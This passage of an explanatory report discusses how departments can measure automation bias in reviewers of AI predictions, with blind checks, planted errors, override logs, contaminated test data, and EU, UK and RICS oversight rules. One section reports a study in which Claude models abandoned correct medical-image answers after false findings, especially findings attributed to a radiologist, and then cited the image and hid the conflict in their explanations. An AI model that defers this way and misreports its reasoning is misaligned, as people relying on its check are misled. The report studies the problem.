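The model is right about 90% of the high-scoring buildings and 98% of the low-scoring ones, but it finds only 450 of about 640 valuable buildings, a recall of 70%. The recall estimate is rough because it relies on just six valuable buildings found among 300 low-scoring ones. The true number of missed buildings could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 410, which would put recall between 87% and 52%.

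The expert must not know which side of the cut-off a building comes from, so the department should mix the two samples in one list and remove anything derived from the score. She also needs more evidence than the photograph the model used, or she will miss the medieval frame behind the render just as the model did. The department should sample buildings without a usable image as a third group, because the model never scored them. If it suspects that plain wooden houses score too low, it can sample them at a higher rate than other buildings, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the total.

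Because heritage value is a matter of judgement, two experts should check some of the same buildings without conferring. If they disagree with each other on 10% of buildings and with the model on 12%, most of the model's apparent errors may reflect ordinary disagreement between experts.

The department can use the same sample to test its reviewers. It now has the prediction, the reviewer's final judgement and the blind judgement for each building, so it can count how often reviewers adopted a prediction that the blind judgement contradicts. A council could do this with Extract by having someone trace a boundary from the scan alone and comparing the result with a colleague's corrected draft. This would count the errors that remain after review, which the tool's evaluation left out.

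Accurate software makes this count difficult. If it is wrong about one record in a hundred, a sample of 300 will contain about three wrong predictions, too few to tell a careful reviewer from a careless one.

### Planting wrong predictions

A department can create more such cases by taking buildings that experts have already judged blind, attaching a wrong prediction to each, and putting them in the reviewer's ordinary queue. Airports test security screeners in much the same way. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns immediately afterwards whether she caught it.

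Suppose ten officers each receive 20 records with planted wrong predictions over a year, and they accept the prediction in 80 of the 200. The wrong-advice follow rate is 40%. Officers would have made some of these mistakes unaided, so the department should also show the same buildings to other officers without a prediction. If 15% of the second group's answers match the planted ones, the software accounts for about 25 of the 40 percentage points.

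The result depends heavily on which errors the department plants. Officers would probably catch a score of 5 for a cathedral, just as the online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught most mistyped digits, so the department would learn little from planting such an obvious error. Errors that blind checks have already found in the model's output make a more realistic test. The department should also remove the mark from some buildings that deserve a site visit, since altered scores test mainly for commission errors.

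Planting too many cases would distort the test. If the software is wrong on 10 records in 1,000, adding 20 planted errors nearly triples the error rate officers see, and they may become more suspicious of the software than its real error rate warrants. Officers should know that the department plants cases, but not which ones. Knowing this may make them more careful, so the measured follow rate could be lower than before the tests began. The tests would also give officers some feedback, which heritage work rarely provides.

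The system has to restore the correct record once the officer has submitted her answer, so that no planted score reaches the register. Such tests are better run on closed cases, like the hundred that Camden supplied for its trial, because a false recommendation on a live planning application could delay the owner by weeks.

### Adding a second reviewer

An office may prefer to have a colleague countersign each record. If two reviewers each miss 40 of 100 wrong predictions, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16. But two people who see the same photograph and the same prediction tend to miss the same errors. Suppose both reviewers miss the same 30 wrong predictions, and each independently misses ten of the other 70. Both will then miss about 31, so the second reviewer catches about nine of the first reviewer's 40 misses, rather than the 24 the office might have expected.

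Countersigning may also make a second officer less willing to question a model's score, because he receives it as his colleague's opinion rather than straight from the model. In the double-reading study of breast screening, second readers overruled wrong opinions from an AI more readily than wrong ones from a human.

The second reviewer is more useful if he sees neither the prediction nor the first officer's rating. A third person then settles any large differences between the two ratings. Doing this blind check on every record roughly doubles the cost, so a department would probably keep it for decisions it can't undo, such as a demolition.

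An AI second reader would be much cheaper, but it may defer to a false finding too. In August 2026, Roy and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model first answered from the image alone. It then received a false finding, either from an analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist, and answered again. The researchers counted how often a model gave up an answer that had been correct:

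| | False finding from a tool | False finding attributed to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

The two models between these in the vendor's ranking also deferred much more to the supposed radiologist. The sample is tiny, and the radiologist's name may not be the cause, because the models had to call the tool to get its finding, whereas the radiologist's was included in the question. Either way, if a department pastes an officer's conclusion into the prompt, the model could easily repeat her mistake and appear to confirm it.

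A reader probably wouldn't notice the problem from the model's explanation. When a model gave up a correct answer, it almost never mentioned the conflict, and it usually cited the image as its reason. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normal, domed diaphragm, but after the false finding it reported that the dome was gone. An instruction to verify automated findings against the image reduced Haiku's errors from 83% to 50% and left Opus 5 at one in 13, but the researchers tried the instruction only with the tool.

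The obvious precaution is to run the AI second reader first, save its answer, and only then compare it with the officer's.

### Reading an override log

Most review software can record how often reviewers change a prediction. This override rate costs nothing to collect, and managers may take a low one as proof that the software works. Two invented departments, each with 1,000 reviewed records, show why it isn't:

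| | Accurate software, attentive reviewers | Weaker software, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong predictions that reviewers corrected | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong predictions left in the records | 10 | 170 |

A high rate is just as ambiguous, since reviewers may be correcting errors or rejecting good predictions. To tell which, the department needs to know how many predictions were wrong, and the log doesn't contain that.

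Comparisons within a log are more informative. If the department assigns records to officers at random and one officer overrides nothing in 500 records while her colleagues override 3%, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. She may be inattentive, or her colleagues may be too quick to object. A blind check on a few dozen of the records would help to decide which. A sudden fall in everyone's override rate after a software update also deserves a check, because the new version may be better or just more persuasive.

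The log can also record whether an officer opened the archive file before she agreed. An approval after six seconds with no file open is a warning sign, although some buildings need no more time than that. If managers turn any of these figures into a target, officers can meet it by opening files they don't read or changing scores by a point.

Asking officers whether they trust the software is no substitute for a blind check. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) reviewed research on AI in government for *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the British public sector. They found that some officials use tools they have misgivings about, while others trust a tool but don't use it. They also found some evidence that officials selectively follow recommendations that confirm what they already suspected. In a log, these cases look the same as cases where the software changed the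 official's mind.

### Why reviewed records make poor test data

A department with thousands of reviewed records will be tempted to use them to test the next version of its model. If the reviewers saw the current model's predictions, the test result will probably be too favourable.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with online workers. The workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination, and attached any of 20 labels that applied, such as one for mistrust of vaccines. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups also saw labels suggested by a language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama. The researchers then scored each model against the workers' labels, using the F1 score that Dabrock and colleagues used in Stockholm:

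| Reference labels | GPT-4 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| From workers who saw no suggestions | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| From workers who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models' labels were the same in both rows. Their scores rose because the workers' labels had moved closer to them. The workers also found 19 conversation excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data when they had GPT-4's suggestions, compared with four when they had no suggestions.

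Agreement between workers rose too, so it would not have exposed the problem. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose was 8% when they had not seen the labels and 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. The workers with suggestions felt more confident but were no faster.

Schroeder and colleagues did not test experts, who might resist the suggestions more. Even without suggestions, agreement among the workers was only low or medium. Some suggestions may have improved the labels by pointing out a theme that a tired worker had missed. But where the right label is a matter of judgement, nobody can tell from the higher score how much the suggestions improved the labels and how much they just influenced the workers.

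A second model would not be a neutral reference either. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so the two models agreed with each other more than either did with unaided workers. People label less consistently than models do, which could explain part of the gap. The models may also interpret the labels similarly to each other but differently from people.

In the earlier example of a thousand records, the software was wrong on 100, and reviewers who saw its predictions let 55 of those errors through. They also wrongly overruled 45 of its 900 correct predictions. If the department tests the software against the reviewed records as if they were the truth, it will count 90 errors, made up of the 45 that reviewers caught and the 45 correct predictions they overruled. It will count the 55 errors they accepted as correct predictions. The measured accuracy of 91% is close to the true 90% only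 because the reviewers' two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. A developer who studied the 90 supposed errors to improve the software would be misled about half of them.

If the department trains the next model on these records, the model will learn the 55 errors as correct answers, and officers will see them again as predictions. Foka and colleagues have described bias loops of this kind in heritage collections. To break the loop, a department can note on each record whether the reviewer saw a prediction and which version of the model made it. It can also keep its blind sample out of all training data, so that it can test every new version on records that no earlier version has influenced.

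### What the EU's AI Act requires

None of these checks is a general legal requirement, but several sets of rules come close to requiring them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as amended in July 2026, mentions automation bias by name and applies to "high-risk" systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it.

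Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The students in Skitka's study knew that their automated aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions, though warnings did reduce the influence of biased advice in Vicente and Matute's experiments. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the awareness duty hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier's on-screen warning does not change how many records the office requires an officer to clear in a day.

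Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification systems. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although national or EU law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities. The article does not require the checks to be blind, and because both people start from the match the system proposed, they could make the same mistake.

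The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. This year's amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain listed areas, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Heritage inventories and planning tools appear to fall outside the eight listed areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A Swedish municipality that screens buildings by heritage indicator score is not working in any of these areas. Adding or removing a reviewer would not change a system's classification, which depends on its purpose. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, draws this point from the Commission's draft guidelines.

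Software for inspecting structures comes closer to the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples page classes a system that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, because its failure could kill people. It does not class software that predicts maintenance needs as high-risk, because other safeguards remain in place. A crack detector for periodic inspections is more like the maintenance software. Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, also concludes that software for assessing the condition of structures is not high-risk, and calls this counterintuitive because civil engineers would regard it as the most safety-critical use. The heavy-object example suggests that Samsami goes too far in excluding bridges from the high-risk category altogether, but it concerns a bridge in use, not an inspection.

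An office could still come under the Act through its checks on staff. The employment area includes software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. An AI system that ranked officers by their override logs might therefore be high-risk, even though the heritage model they review is not.

### Duties on British officials and surveyors

The AI Act does not govern how English councils use Extract or PlanAssist. The nearest British equivalent is in data protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

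Refusing a homeowner's extension could well qualify as a significant decision. A heritage score for a warehouse probably would not, since it is not a decision about a person. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds might not be meaningfully involved, but the Act doesn't set a minimum review time or a share of errors she must catch.

Older principles of public law also apply. When Parliament gives an official a discretion, she must exercise it herself and must not "fetter" it, for example by applying a policy without considering the case in front of her. Zerilli and colleagues argue that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches these principles. An applicant who made this argument would have to show how the official reached her decision, and an override log with approval times could become evidence. The guide's survey of public bodies in six other countries,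 including Germany, Canada and Australia, found that automation bias had not yet become a major legal concern in any of them. The guide predicts more litigation over public-sector algorithms.

Surveyors have more specific duties. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out rules that have bound RICS members and RICS-regulated firms since 9 March 2026. The rules apply wherever AI has a material impact on a surveying service, for example when it recommends which part of a building to investigate for a fault. The surveyor must decide whether the output is reliable enough for its purpose and record her assumptions and concerns in writing. A named surveyor must accept responsibility for using the output.

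Firms that produce large numbers of outputs don't have to assess each one, but they must examine random samples at regular intervals. This rule comes closest of all these to requiring a blind check, but the standard doesn't set a sample size or require firms to hide the output from the person checking it. A firm might look at ten AI condition scores, find them all reasonable and consider its duty done. Even if those ten checks had been blind, finding no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

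RICS's *Response to consultation on the Responsible use of AI professional standard* (2025) reports that its expert group rejected a suggestion that outside auditors should examine firms' AI. The group thought this would be so onerous and costly that it would discourage firms from using AI, though a firm may still commission an audit. The group also refused to let a disclaimer replace the surveyor's decision, because every client should get the benefit of human judgement. Of the consultation's respondents, 61% thought the standard's expectations were realistic, and others worried about the paperwork for small firms.

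American rules protect the inspector's judgement more indirectly. Samsami searched the federal bridge inspection standards and found no mention of AI or drones. The standards do require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge and take an active part throughout the inspection. She can still accept a wrong mark, but she at least has the bridge in front of her when she does.

### Whether a duty of oversight helps

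Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, has criticised laws that rely on human oversight. In Samsami's summary, such laws make people responsible without giving them the information, time or standing to control the software, and so give the software undeserved legitimacy. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher in Germany, similarly complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once a human is involved.

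An office can formally meet such a duty with very little review. At four minutes a record, one officer would need 667 hours for the 10,000 buildings in the municipality above. If her manager allows 100 hours, she has 36 seconds per record. The office could still truthfully state that a qualified person had reviewed every score. Samsami therefore wants organisations to state their review capacity as a number, next to the volume of output it has to cover, so that an auditor can see when the two don't match.

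Defenders of the duty can reply that a check does no good unless someone has the authority to overrule the software. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had that authority and used it when the displayed scores were wrong. Accountability may also make reviewers more careful. In the public-sector research that Zerilli and colleagues reviewed, it seemed to counteract some of the effects of automation bias. These are good reasons to keep a responsible person in the process, but they don't show that she will catch errors in 36 seconds. Green's criticism therefore still applies wherever nobody has measured what the reviewer catches.

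Cost is a weaker objection to measuring automation bias than the RICS group's view of outside audits might suggest. At 15 minutes each, the 350 blind checks in the example would take about 88 hours, or 13% of the time for a full review. The office's own staff could do them if they had not seen the scores. A small municipality without a heritage officer would have to borrow an expert, perhaps from a neighbouring municipality that needs the same help.

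More radically, Zerilli and colleagues also argue that where software clearly outperforms people at a task, people should be stopped from changing its output, because their corrections could make it worse. Some of Extract's work might qualify, since its unreviewed drafts gave the date of a tree preservation order correctly far more often than records made by hand. But before a department could take decisions about heritage value away from its officers, it would have to show that the model judges buildings better than they do, which would require blind judgements from experts for comparison.
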